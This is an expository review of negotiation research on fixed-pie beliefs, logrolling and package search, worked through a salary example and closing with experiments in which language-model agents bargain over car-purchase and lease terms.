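Asking people to guess what the counterpart earned from the final deal is less informative than asking for the whole table, because different beliefs can produce the same guess. After a negotiation, some people suppose that the other side did about as well as they did. A candidate who believed this and accepted the compromise would guess that the employer earned 70 points. A candidate who assumed a fixed pie instead would also guess 70, since 140 − 70 = 70. The two guesses differ only if the deal is unequal or efficient. After the good trade, for example, the first candidate would guess 100 and the second would guess 40.

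### How common the mistake is

An early sign that people start out missing trades came from a simulated market. In *Integrative bargaining in a competitive market* (Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, buyers and sellers could make deals with several partners in a fixed amount of time. Their deals became more integrative as they gained experience. They may have begun by assuming conflict and then learned better, or they may have understood the possibilities from the start and got better at finding good packages by trial and error. The record of deals can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include what the negotiators believed.

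In two studies, Thompson and Hastie asked negotiators to estimate their counterpart's payoffs at different points in a negotiation. Most began by expecting the counterpart's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise while bargaining, mostly within the first few minutes. Negotiators who judged the counterpart's interests accurately did better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

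Their companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found the same starting assumption in numerical estimates, rating-scale answers, and what negotiators said when thinking aloud. This agreement matters because filling in a blank table is an odd task, and people might produce a mirror image only for lack of a better idea. They would be less likely to volunteer the same belief while thinking aloud. Participants who continued to miss or underestimate the chance of joint gain were less successful than those who saw it, so the assumption seems to do most harm to people who keep it.

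Some of the best evidence for the second view comes from compatible issues, where both sides prefer the same option and neither has to concede anything to reach it. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that about one agreement in five missed an option that both sides preferred. They called such deals *lose-lose agreements*. Bazerman reports that 39% of pairs missed the shared best option on at least one of two compatible issues. If misses on the two issues were independent, that would correspond to a miss rate of about 22% on each issue, which is close to Thompson and Hrebec's figure.

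Some of these misses may happen when a negotiator pretends to disagree, as in the bluffs O'Connor and Carnevale studied, and the bluff goes wrong. But a negotiator who hides a shared preference still knows what they want, and would agree if their counterpart asked for it outright. When a pair ends up with something both dislike, at least one of them has usually misread the other or held back for no gain.

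Negotiators sometimes miss compatible interests even when the conversation contains enough information to reveal them. *They saw a negotiation* found in its first experiment that observers with no stake in the outcome were more likely to notice these interests than the negotiators themselves. In a second experiment, which compared people who only watched, greater involvement made observers who sided with one party less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. This suggests that being busy with bargaining doesn't fully explain what negotiators miss, and that taking a side can make people less perceptive even when they only have to listen.

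The strength of the fixed-pie belief varies with the type of conflict and the number of parties. Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen (2000), in *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions*, found that people held it more strongly when they negotiated over interests than when they disagreed about values or the right answer to a problem. Nearly all of this research uses payoff tables, which set up conflicts of interest. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, found across three studies that people in multiparty negotiations held the belief less strongly than people in pairs, and bargained more integratively. Results from two-person laboratory games may therefore overstate how common the belief is in negotiation generally.

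### What people make of a logrolling offer

If only one side sees the trade, that side can propose it. Since offers reveal priorities, a logrolling offer might also weaken the recipient's belief that the two sides' interests are completely opposed.

Moran and Ritov (2002), in *Initial Perceptions in Negotiations*, tested whether it does. They first showed, in a simulated competitive market, that the mix of options in an opening offer influenced the final agreement beyond what the offer's overall value would predict. They then asked inexperienced negotiators to evaluate and answer opening offers, some logrolling and some distributive, in a hypothetical negotiation. They considered three reasons why a logrolling offer might help. It might seem cooperative, the recipient might learn from it how the two sides' interests fit together, or it might set an *anchor* on each issue, a starting point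 that pulls later proposals towards it.

The results supported only the anchoring explanation. Counteroffers stayed close to the opening offer on each issue, so logrolling offers brought a higher profit to the person who made them and a higher combined profit to both parties. Participants did not necessarily find the logrolling offers more attractive, and the offers did not seem to affect the fixed-pie assumption.

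The salary example shows how both results can be true at once. Suppose the employer is choosing between two opening offers:

| Opening offer | Employer | Candidate | After the candidate wins two more remote days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest salary, two remote days | 120 | 50 | Employer 100, candidate 100 |
| Salary level 2, one remote day | 80 | 45 | Employer 60, candidate 95 |

The candidate sees only their own points, so the two offers look about equally poor, and the first doesn't seem especially friendly. If the candidate responds to either offer by asking for two more remote days and the employer agrees, the second offer leads to 155 points and the first to the best joint payoff, though the candidate never learns that the trade was a good one.

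This counts against the strong form of the second view, which holds that people must recognise that the fixed-pie assumption is wrong before they can trade. It also limits how much negotiators can learn from offers, because someone who thinks they already know the counterpart's priorities has little reason to infer them. The participants were inexperienced and the negotiation was hypothetical, so practised negotiators might learn more from an offer.

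### What weakens the assumption

Experience helps negotiators only if it includes information about the opponent's interests. In *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation*, Thompson and DeHarpport (1994) had pairs complete four bargaining tasks. After each task, some people received a full account of the opponent's interests, others learned only how the opponent had done, and a control group learned nothing about the opponent. Full feedback led to more accurate judgments and more integrative agreements in later tasks, but feedback on outcomes alone improved neither.

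The example shows why negotiators can learn so little from an outcome. Suppose the candidate settles for the compromise and then learns that the employer got 70 points. The fixed-pie assumption predicts that result. A negotiator could make a hundred such compromises, learn the result each time, and always find the belief confirmed. Outside the laboratory, people rarely learn even the other side's result, and they almost never get a full account of what the other side wanted.

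People can also drop the assumption when they have a reason to be accurate. De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000), in *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, told some negotiators that they would be accountable for how they negotiated. When they bargained face to face in the first experiment, these negotiators held weaker fixed-pie beliefs and reached more integrative agreements. In the second, the experimenters kept the exchange of information the same for everyone, and accountable negotiators still revised their beliefs more, apparently because they thought harder about the same facts.

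Clear signals from the counterpart can also weaken or strengthen the assumption that interests are opposed. In the first experiment by Pietroni and colleagues, 98 students in Amsterdam made offers to a computer-simulated buyer, which expressed anger or happiness about each issue separately. When the buyer expressed happiness about the hard disk (the students' more important issue) and anger about the monitor, the students were less inclined to think that the buyer shared their priorities. They held out for more on the hard disk and asked for less on the monitor, which is the start of a logrolling deal. When the emotions were reversed, the students became more inclined to think that the buyer shared their priorities, and they demanded more on the monitor than on the hard disk.

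A second experiment, with 64 students in Chieti, replaced the written reactions with photographs of an angry or smiling face and changed the issues to a company car and a bonus trip. The belief shifted in the same directions. Evidently people revise the assumption when a counterpart's displeasure points to a particular issue, even though a logrolling offer, which they would have to interpret, may not change it. But these students bargained with a script that kept asking for a better offer, and the experimenters stopped before any agreement. The experiments therefore show that beliefs and demands changed and provide no evidence on joint payoffs. They also show how easily the cue could mislead, since a counterpart can fake anger as well as state false priorities.

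### Concern for the other side, combined with firmness

The psychologist Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition (1973) suggests that kinder negotiators would find more trades, since people who want the counterpart to do well have more reason to share information and solve problems together. According to Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's dual concern theory (1986), however, concern for the other side leads to joint gain only in people who also hold firmly to their own interests, because considerate negotiators who don't will just give in. Researchers call this firmness *resistance to yielding*.

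*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) compared the two theories in a meta-analysis of 28 studies. Prosocial negotiators, who cared about both sides' results, were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones. These differences appeared when resistance to yielding was high or unknown but not when it was low, as dual concern theory predicts.

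In the salary example, two considerate negotiators with no particular target could stop at the compromise, which seems fair and avoids an argument. Suppose instead that each refuses to accept less than 90 points but also wants the other to be satisfied. Only one of the 25 packages gives both sides that much, the lowest salary with four remote days. They can't reach it by meeting halfway, so they have to look for another kind of deal. Two selfish negotiators with the same targets could also agree on that package, but each may keep pressing the other to give way instead of looking for it.

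According to De Dreu, negotiators' concern for themselves rises when they have ambitious goals or good outside alternatives, or must answer to the people they represent. Their concern for the counterpart rises when they expect to deal with that person again, feel empathy, or see the counterpart as part of their own group. Accountability encourages accuracy when negotiators must explain how they negotiated, and firmness when they must satisfy constituents. De Dreu warns that pressure from constituents often hinders joint gain.

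Effect sizes in the meta-analysis also depended on features of the studies, including whether participants were doing a class exercise, whether the study had been published, and how the researchers treated pairs who failed to agree. The treatment of these pairs matters especially for firmness, because firm negotiators may reach better deals but also walk away more often. An average over completed deals alone would then overstate how well they do.

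### Whether the belief causes the missed trades

Thompson and Hastie found a link between accurate beliefs and higher payoffs, but openness could produce both. An employer who talks openly about the wage bill helps the candidate form accurate beliefs and also makes it easier to reach a good deal. Two guarded negotiators will exchange little information, settle in the middle, and finish still believing that their interests are opposed. If this explanation is right, negotiators are guarded because they fear exploitation, and they reach worse deals and keep the mistaken belief because they are guarded.

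The two can also reinforce each other. De Dreu describes how negotiators ask questions that can only confirm what they already think. In work he cites by Kristina Diekmann and colleagues, people who expected a competitive counterpart lowered their own demands, and the counterpart then demanded more. A candidate who expects a fight over remote days may never ask whether the employer minds them.

But guardedness can't fully explain why negotiators assume their interests are opposed. Neutral observers noticed shared interests that the negotiators had missed in the same conversation, and accountable negotiators revised their beliefs more than others who had received the same information. Most people in Thompson and Hastie's studies also believed this when they entered the negotiation, before anyone had been guarded with them.

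It is harder to show that correcting the belief leads to better deals. In *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, accountability improved agreements in face-to-face bargaining, but accountable negotiators may also have talked more openly. The feedback experiment comes closest to showing this, because people who learned what their opponents had wanted did better in later tasks. But that information could have helped either by teaching them to look for differences in general or by giving them specific knowledge to reuse.

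Thompson and Hrebec report that people sometimes settle for a worse option even when they realize that their interests are compatible. This can happen more easily on issues that the two sides prioritize differently. A candidate who learns that the employer puts salary first can propose the good trade, or can use the knowledge to tell a fixed-pie lie and claim more. If the candidate lies and gets salary level 1 with four remote days, the joint payoff falls from 200 points to 185, so understanding the employer better can make the deal less efficient.

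Two negotiators who drop the assumption still don't know which way to trade, so they could make the bad trade. They also have to discover how much each of them values each issue and then find a package that uses the difference.

These experiments tested people, so they can't show whether a language model starts a negotiation with the same fixed-pie assumption. A researcher could easily test this with the blank payoff table, by showing the model its own points and asking it to estimate the counterpart's before the first message. Asking the model directly about the fixed-pie assumption would be a poor substitute, because a model trained on negotiation textbooks could explain the mistake and still fill in a mirror image of its own table. Repeating the test during the bargaining would show whether the model learns, but not whether its offers use what it has learned.

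## Third view: good packages are hard to find

Two negotiators may trust each other and expect their priorities to differ, yet still not know which trade to make. The third view is that they settle for a compromise because they run out of time, memory or patience before they find a better deal.

This explanation looks strongest when there are many issues, because each new issue multiplies the number of packages. With five options per issue, two issues make 25 packages and eight make 390,625. Sixteen issues with seven options each make about 33 trillion. Examining them all at one per second would take about a million years.

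### What someone could do with both payoff tables

Someone who can see both tables can find the highest joint payoff one issue at a time, as with New Recruit, so the number of packages is no obstacle. For 16 issues with seven options each, this takes only 112 additions.

It is harder to find the package that is best for one side while still giving the other a set number of points. A negotiator can't settle this one issue at a time, because how much to concede on salary depends on how much the counterpart has already gained elsewhere. This is the knapsack problem again, and the rule of conceding first wherever it costs least per point gained can fail when issues have fixed options. Suppose a negotiator can concede any of three all-or-nothing issues, and the counterpart must get at least 60 points:

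| Issue | Counterpart gains | Negotiator loses | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |

A negotiator following the rule concedes A first, which isn't enough, and then B or C, losing 35 points in total. Conceding only B and C would give the counterpart exactly 60 points and lose the negotiator only 30.

A program can find the right answer without trying every package. It takes the issues one at a time and, for each total the counterpart could have reached so far, keeps only the combination that gives the negotiator the most points. It can discard the other combinations with the same total because any choices on the remaining issues would add the same points to each of them. With 16 issues, seven options per issue and totals from 0 to 1,000, this takes about 112,000 steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Knapsack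 problems get much harder when the totals are very large, but experimenters usually write payoff tables in small whole numbers.

So if the search is hard, the reason must be that negotiators can't see the counterpart's table.

### How little a refusal reveals

Suppose there are ten issues and a negotiator wants to know only the counterpart's priority ranking. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings, so identifying the right one takes about 22 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Even if the negotiator could design every offer so that the counterpart would accept it under exactly half of the remaining rankings, the negotiator might need responses to 22 offers.

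Most offers are less informative than that. If an offer is so ambitious that the counterpart would refuse it under 90% of the possible rankings, a refusal rules out only the other 10% and provides about 0.15 bits. A negotiator who received only such refusals would need 144 of them to identify the counterpart's ranking.

These figures overstate the problem. A counteroffer reveals more than a refusal, and a negotiator can make a good trade without knowing the full ranking. A counterpart who states their ranking provides all 22 bits in one sentence. The search is this slow only if the parties won't disclose their priorities, don't believe each other or don't think to ask, so this explanation depends partly on the other two.

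### Trial and error

Pruitt and Lewis (1975), as summarized by Yao and colleagues, studied two ways of finding a good package. In the first, negotiators exchange information until one of them understands the other's payoffs well enough to devise a trade. In the second, which Pruitt and Lewis called "heuristic trial and error", a negotiator proposes various packages that are about equally good for themselves, watches the reactions, and accepts a lower payoff only after exploring the packages at that level. Pruitt later found that some negotiators reached joint gains this way without understanding the other side's priorities.

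Trial and error works well in the salary example. Suppose the candidate offers packages one at a time, starting with the one worth the most points to the candidate and working down through all 25 if necessary. An employer who insists on at least 100 points would refuse six offers and accept the seventh, the lowest salary with four remote days. Each side gets 100 points, and the candidate doesn't need to know why the employer agreed.

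The same method fails with eight issues. Suppose four have the same payoffs as salary and the other four have the same payoffs as remote days. The best trade gives each side 400 points, but the candidate prefers 21,352 other packages to it. An employer who insists on 400 points would have to refuse all of them first.

A much faster method follows a pattern Kelley described in 1966, in which negotiators concede slowly on their low-priority issues and hold firm on the others. A candidate who starts by asking for everything and then gives way one level at a time on the four salary-like issues reaches the best trade after 16 concessions, still without knowing anything about the employer.

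This is a serious objection to the third view, because it shows that the number of packages is a poor guide to how hard the search is. But Kelley's rule works so well here because everything the candidate can give up at little loss is valuable to the employer. If some issues mattered little to either side, the candidate would waste concessions on them and would have to learn from the employer's reactions which ones to skip. The rule also requires patience, because a negotiator who gives way a little on everything, which may feel more reasonable, ends up with the compromise.

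### Moving towards the counterpart's last offer

Software agents that negotiate on behalf of people or companies face the same search, and their designers have to spell out how to do it. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, proposed a method with two steps:

1. Find the packages that are worth as much to you as your own last offer.
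2. From these, propose the one most similar to the counterpart's last offer.

The counterpart would presumably accept their own proposal, so they are more likely to accept an offer close to it. Faratin and colleagues give the example of a seller who asks £20 for a service. The buyer knows nothing else about the seller but can reasonably guess that the seller would prefer £18 to £10.

Suppose the employer has offered salary level 2 with one remote day, and the candidate has asked for salary level 3 with four. The employer's offer is worth 80 points to the employer. No other package is worth exactly 80, so let the employer consider anything within five points of it. To measure similarity, count how many levels each package is from the candidate's request:

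| Package | Employer | Candidate | Levels from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary level 2, one remote day | 80 | 45 | 4 |
| Salary level 1, three remote days | 85 | 85 | 3 |
| Salary level 1, four remote days | 75 | 110 | 2 |

The employer proposes salary level 1 with four remote days. The employer loses five points and the candidate gains 65, so the joint payoff rises from 125 to 185. The employer found this trade without estimating the candidate's priorities. One salary level is worth as much to the employer as two and a half remote days, so it could offer many more days by lowering the salary and get closer to the request.

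The method ignored whether the candidate would value the change. If the candidate had put salary first, with the stakes reversed, the same step would have raised the candidate's payoff from 60 points to 65 and lowered the employer's by five, leaving the joint payoff unchanged. The employer also missed an option it would have preferred in the original example, where three remote days at salary level 1 would have given both sides 85 points.

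If no trade at the current level of payoff leads to agreement, the agent can concede and then look for trades at a lower level. It can base the size of its concession on the time remaining or on how the counterpart has behaved. Faratin and colleagues' algorithm searches by *hill climbing*, making small changes to a package and keeping those that improve it. They report that its average running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

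The designer still has to define similarity, which is harder for issues without a numerical scale. Yellow is closer to orange than to violet in warmth, for example, but a car buyer might care more about how visible a colour is. The method also allows bluffing. A seller who opens at £40 instead of £20 pulls the buyer's offers upwards, and Faratin and colleagues expect this seller to do better.

### Learning priorities from concessions

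An agent can instead estimate the counterpart's weights and use the estimate to search for good packages. Programmers call such an estimate an *opponent model*. Many of these models use the same assumption as Kelley, that people give way first on what matters least to them.

A *frequency model* counts how often the counterpart leaves each issue unchanged from one offer to the next. Suppose the candidate makes three offers, lowering the salary from level 4 to 3 to 2 but asking for four remote days each time. The employer starts with an estimated weight of 0.5 for each issue and adds 0.1 whenever the candidate leaves that issue unchanged. The estimate for remote days rises to 0.7 and the estimate for salary stays at 0.5, which are 58% and 42% of the total. The candidate's real weights are 71% and 29%, so the model ranks the issues correctly but understates the difference between them.

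A *Bayesian model* gives each possible set of priorities a probability, then raises or lowers it depending on how well those priorities would explain the counterpart's offers. Suppose the employer first thinks the candidate is equally likely to care most about salary or remote days, and assumes that people concede on their less important issue four times in five. The probability that remote days matter most rises from 50% to 80% after the candidate's first concession on salary, and to 94% after the second.

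That confidence depends on the four-in-five assumption. A candidate who cared most about salary could open with a very high salary demand and then lower it twice for show, which would mislead both models. The computation also grows quickly as issues are added. With ten issues, a Bayesian model that considered every ranking would have to update more than three million probabilities after each offer.

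Faratin and colleagues chose similarity partly because explicit models are hard to build and an agent needs a separate one for each counterpart. They also thought such a model would become reliable only after many encounters. In a one-off negotiation, the starting probabilities may be wrong and the agent may see too few offers to correct them.

### Settling issues together or one at a time

The search also depends on the procedure, and some procedures allow only compromise. If the employer and candidate must settle salary before they discuss remote days, neither can trade a concession on one for a gain on the other.

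*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* calculates what this separation can cost. In one example, parties A and B divide three goods. A makes an offer in the first round, and if B refuses, B makes an offer in the second and last round, by which time every good has shrunk to half its size. A full-sized good is worth the following:

| Good | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
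| 3 | 3 | 0.25 |

B could wait and take everything in the second round, which would be worth half of 1.75, or 0.875 points, so A must offer B that much in the first round. If they negotiate all three goods as a package, A can give B this value entirely from good 1. A then gives up only 0.875 points and keeps the rest, worth 5.125.

Now suppose they negotiate goods 1 and 2 together but good 3 separately. B could get half of good 3 by waiting, so A has to give B half of it, worth 0.125 points to B and 1.5 to A. B again ends up with 0.875 points in total, but A gets only 3.75, which is 1.375 less than without the separation.

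The paper proves that neither party does better by splitting the issues into separate negotiations than by bargaining over the whole package, no matter who makes the first offer. This holds even when the parties are uncertain about each other's payoffs. However, the proof assumes that both can work out their best offers by reasoning backwards from the deadline. People may find a large package too much to think about, even if a perfect reasoner would do best by bargaining over it.

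In the older experiments that Yao and colleagues review, people restricted to one issue at a time did worse than people who could offer only packages. Part of the reason is that an issue the parties have already settled can no longer be traded. The restriction also limits what the parties can learn. Drawing partly on Hyder, Prietula and Weingart (2000), Yao and colleagues point out that successive offers on one issue show only which options the counterpart prefers on that issue. If a candidate asks for salary level 4, then 3, then 2, the employer can tell that they want more money, but not how many remote days they would give up for it.

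Bargaining tactics can also distract negotiators from looking for good packages. Yao and colleagues describe how single-issue bargaining can spiral, with each side defending its position and justifying its demands. Negotiators who are busy arguing for a higher salary have less attention for what they could learn from the other side's offers. Competitive arguments do contain clues, since people rarely fight hard over something unimportant to them, but negotiators use them to win concessions rather than to understand the other side.

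Package offers help only if someone notices the pattern in them. Yao and colleagues studied senior managers and found that those who made many package offers understood the counterpart's priorities better and reached higher joint payoffs if they also tended to think *holistically*, that is, to look for relationships between things instead of considering each separately.

### What happens when there are more issues

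Adding issues could help negotiators, who would have more to trade, but it could also hurt them because they would have more to keep track of. Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, tested both ideas by combining results from 38,063 negotiations. Joint gains didn't change significantly as the number of issues rose to three, but fell as it rose further. They also examined how often negotiators failed to agree, using data from 21,271 negotiations, and detected no effect of the number of issues.

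This pattern fits the search explanation well. Many packages may be acceptable to both sides even when few are efficient, so people with too much to consider can still reach a deal, but a worse one. However, the comparison is between different studies, and a task with eight issues may differ from one with two in other ways, such as how much there is to gain from trading.

Arnold and O'Connor, in *When less is more*, found in two studies that people with more issues to settle set lower goals and understood their partner's interests less accurately. Negotiators with lower goals may stop searching once they reach the compromise. The loss of accuracy can make a search problem look like the second view's mistaken belief. A negotiator with eight issues may fail to correct the fixed-pie assumption simply because there is too much to take in.

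If people struggle with too many issues at once but lose trades when they settle them separately, they might do better to discuss issues in small groups and leave every group open until the end. *Structuring success* (2026) tested this in two experiments. When there were many issues, negotiators who grouped them did better than those who discussed them all at once. In the second experiment, the benefit appeared only if the groups stayed open until the final agreement. Closing a group early made it harder to coordinate across groups. In a statistical analysis, the benefit was explained by more logrolling and more accurate judgments of the other side.

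Search can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also miss trades when there are only two or three issues. The lose-lose agreements that Thompson and Hrebec counted are especially hard to explain this way, since neither side needs to search through packages to find an option they both want. The third view also predicts that telling negotiators each other's priorities will help more as the number of issues grows.

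### Seven issues against GPT-4

*From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) examined the effect of adding issues within a single task. Each of 32 participants played a tenant negotiating a lease with a landlord played by GPT-4, a language model several generations behind the current ones. The researchers wrote 16 issues with seven options each, and participants negotiated over one, three, five or seven issues at a time, for at most 15 rounds or 15 minutes. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to maximize its own points and to avoid compromises that didn't raise its score.

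Participants earned a similar share of their maximum payoff with one issue and with three, but their share fell sharply at five issues and again at seven. With more issues, they returned to earlier proposals more often, reported more mental effort and felt less confident about the result. Joint payoff didn't change significantly with the number of issues, which suggests that participants were claiming a smaller share of it rather than that both sides were missing trades.

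After these four negotiations, each participant completed four more with a display that estimated what GPT-4 would accept. It showed a row of seven options for each issue. An option was brighter green if it was good for the tenant and the landlord seemed likely to accept it. A bar below showed how close the two sides were to a deal and whom the likely terms favoured.

The display used a Bayesian model that treated each issue separately. At the start, all seven options on an issue were equally probable. If GPT-4 then proposed option 4, the program multiplied that option's probability by 0.8, those of options 3 and 5 by 0.4, and the rest by 0.1. It then rescaled the probabilities to total 100%, which gave option 4 40%, options 3 and 5 20% each, and the other four 5% each. The full model also reduced the probability of options outside the range GPT-4 had proposed so far, and gave its proposals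 less weight if they were erratic.

With the display, participants' payoffs no longer fell significantly as issues were added. Joint payoffs were higher overall, and the parties needed fewer turns to agree. The final deals were closer to the Pareto frontier than before, by 12.4 points with seven issues, 8.9 with five, 5.5 with three and 0.1 with one. The display helped most when there were many issues, as we would expect if people miss good packages because they can't keep track of everything.

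But every participant used the display after practising without it, so experience could explain some of the improvement. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because seeing the display first might have changed how people negotiated without it. They also report in one place that the display shortened conversations and in another that it lengthened them.

A more basic problem is that the display estimated which options GPT-4 would accept on each issue, but not which issues mattered most to it. The researchers had given the issues equal weight so that only their number would vary, which left little room for logrolling. On rent, deposit and lease length, for example, the middle options give a joint payoff of 335 points and the best package gives 355. Two negotiators who compromised on all three would lose only about 6% of the possible joint payoff, compared with 30% in the salary example.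 The experiment is better evidence that people lose track of issues when there are many than that this causes them to miss trades.

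## Fourth view: language models know the priorities but do not trade on them

If negotiators miss trades only because good packages are hard to find, knowing the counterpart's priorities should help them a lot. The display in Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's experiment didn't show those priorities. A later experiment gave them to language models, which could then describe what the counterpart wanted but often conceded it without getting much in return.

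In the salary example, suppose the employer and candidate have reached the compromise, at 70 points each, and the employer knows that the candidate cares most about remote days. To logroll, the employer would offer two more remote days in exchange for the lowest salary, which gives each side 100 points. If the employer instead offers the two days and asks for nothing, the candidate gets 120 points and the employer gets 50. The employer has used its knowledge to reach a package on the Pareto frontier, but it is 20 points worse off than under the compromise.

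### A car purchase with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer and seller had to agree on the price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, vehicle model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side's payoff was a weighted sum over these terms, known only to that side, with new random weights for each negotiation. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but on terms such as the vehicle model they might want the same option or different ones. The researchers scaled each side's payoff so that 0 was its walk-away value and 1 was its best possible deal.

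The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some agents received a list that sorted the counterpart's preferences into critical, important and flexible. Their prompt also told them to demand something in return for every concession on the counterpart's critical items, and to push hardest for things that mattered to them but not to the counterpart. These agents therefore didn't have to discover logrolling themselves.

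The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions:

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Joint payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyers' gain is about three times its standard error, but the sellers' loss could be due to chance. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. These results suggest that the information didn't help the sellers who had it.

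The payoffs in the table are averages over completed deals, and more negotiations failed when only the seller was told what the buyer wanted. If each failure counts as zero, informing the seller did not help either side: the sellers' average payoff falls from 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyers' goes from about 0.57 to 0.56.

### What the agents knew and what they did with it

To check what the agents believed, the researchers had a language model extract each statement about the counterpart's wishes from the agents' written reasoning. A statement counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important features and the direction the counterpart preferred, such as a lower price. Accuracy among informed agents passed about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, though it rose more slowly for sellers than for buyers. Before any offer was made, one informed buyer wrote that the seller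 wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's top three priorities.

The researchers then compared each offer with the same agent's previous offer, using two measures:

- *Concession toward the counterpart* adds up how far the new offer moves in the directions the agent believes the counterpart prefers. For each feature f that the agent mentions as a wish of the counterpart, let d be +1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if less, and let Δ be the change in the offer on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is the sum of max(0, d × Δ), so moves in the other direction don't count.
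- *Own gain* is the average change, in the agent's own preferred direction, on the K features that matter most to that agent.

In the salary example, each level is a quarter of the scale. An employer who adds two remote days to its offer makes a concession of 0.5. Its own gain on its top priority is 0.5 if it also lowers the salary by two levels, and zero if it leaves the salary alone.

When agents in the car negotiations made concessions, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had information, that side tended to get the least for its concessions.

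However, a low own gain doesn't always mean an agent is trading badly. Suppose the employer opens with the lowest salary and no remote days, then concedes one remote day at a time until it reaches the best trade. Its own gain on salary is zero at every step, because it asked for the lowest salary from the start. The measure also gives the top K features equal weight. If K is 2, swapping two remote days for two salary levels scores zero as well, although the swap earns the employer 30 points.

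The final deals provide better evidence. When buyer and seller wanted different vehicle models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the issue. Sellers who gave way on the vehicle model or interior got almost the same price as those who got their way, with an average difference of less than $1,000. A logrolling seller would have charged more for the interior the buyer wanted. Sellers had plenty of room to do so, because price made up only 17% of the buyer's payoff, while these other choices made up more than half.

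The format may have encouraged such giveaways. When responding to an offer, agents listed only the terms they wanted to change, and the counterpart's offer filled in the rest. An agent that haggled only over the price therefore accepted the counterpart's choices for the other nine terms.

### Writing down a trade before each offer

A second experiment tested whether the agents needed a reminder to ask for something in return. Before every offer, both agents had to fill in a template. They named a feature to concede and explained why they would lose little by giving it up, named a feature to demand, and combined the two into a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

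The template didn't make the deals more efficient. The table shows how far the completed deals were from the Pareto frontier, measured on the same payoff scales:

| Condition | Distance from the frontier | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side informed, no template | 0.084 | 5% |
| Neither side informed, template | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both sides informed, no template | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both sides informed, template | 0.058 | 20% |

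DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain from the template either.

One exchange suggests why. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller countered with the accessories package, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade by itself, but both sides were demanding a gain on the trade-in allowance. The template covered one exchange and gave the agents no plan for when the counterpart wanted something incompatible.

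### How much of this is a failure to logroll

The same table contains evidence against the strongest form of the fourth view, because the agents' knowledge of each other's priorities evidently did affect the packages they agreed on. Telling both sides each other's priorities reduced the distance from the frontier by more than a third, from 0.084 to 0.053. With DeepSeek-R1, the distance fell from 0.109 to 0.074.

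Cosentino and colleagues set a different standard for strategic use of information. They expected a strategic agent to take as much as possible and leave the counterpart barely better off than with no deal. That tests claiming value, and a negotiator could fail it while logrolling well. But logrolling should benefit both sides, and in this study most of the improvement went to the buyers. The sellers resemble the employer who gives away remote days. So the models failed most clearly at claiming value and only partly at logrolling.

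The efficiency gain also looks smaller when failed negotiations are included. In the template experiment, information raised the joint payoff of completed deals from 1.100 to 1.165, but failures rose from 5 in 100 negotiations to 13. With failures counted as zero, the joint payoff was lower with information (1.014) than without it (1.045). The extra failures may be due to chance, since information barely changed the failure rate in the first experiment.

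The agents also had little reason to bargain hard. The researchers set each side's walk-away value at its payoff from the worst contract it could sign, so every other feasible deal was better than no deal. In the salary example, an employer with a walk-away value of zero gains from a package worth 10 points, but an employer who could get 90 elsewhere would have to look for a good trade. The researchers also told agents in the prompts that making a deal was important, and in the final round told them to accept any offer better than walking away, so an agent that gave way was partly following instructions.

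Both models date from 2025, and some newer ones do use disclosed values to claim more for themselves, as Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?*

### Working out priorities is harder than reading them

The informed agents in the car negotiations could copy the counterpart's priorities from their prompt. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to infer the priorities from the conversation. Models from two families held 160 negotiations over five issues with five options each. Two issues had different stakes for the two sides, one was distributive, one was compatible, and one mattered little to either side.

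The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were on the Pareto frontier, compared with 1.1% of packages chosen at random from those both sides would accept. The agents also missed the best option on the compatible issue in 76.6% of deals, about as often as a random choice would. In the experiments Thompson and Hrebec reviewed, people missed it in about one agreement in five, though the tasks differed.

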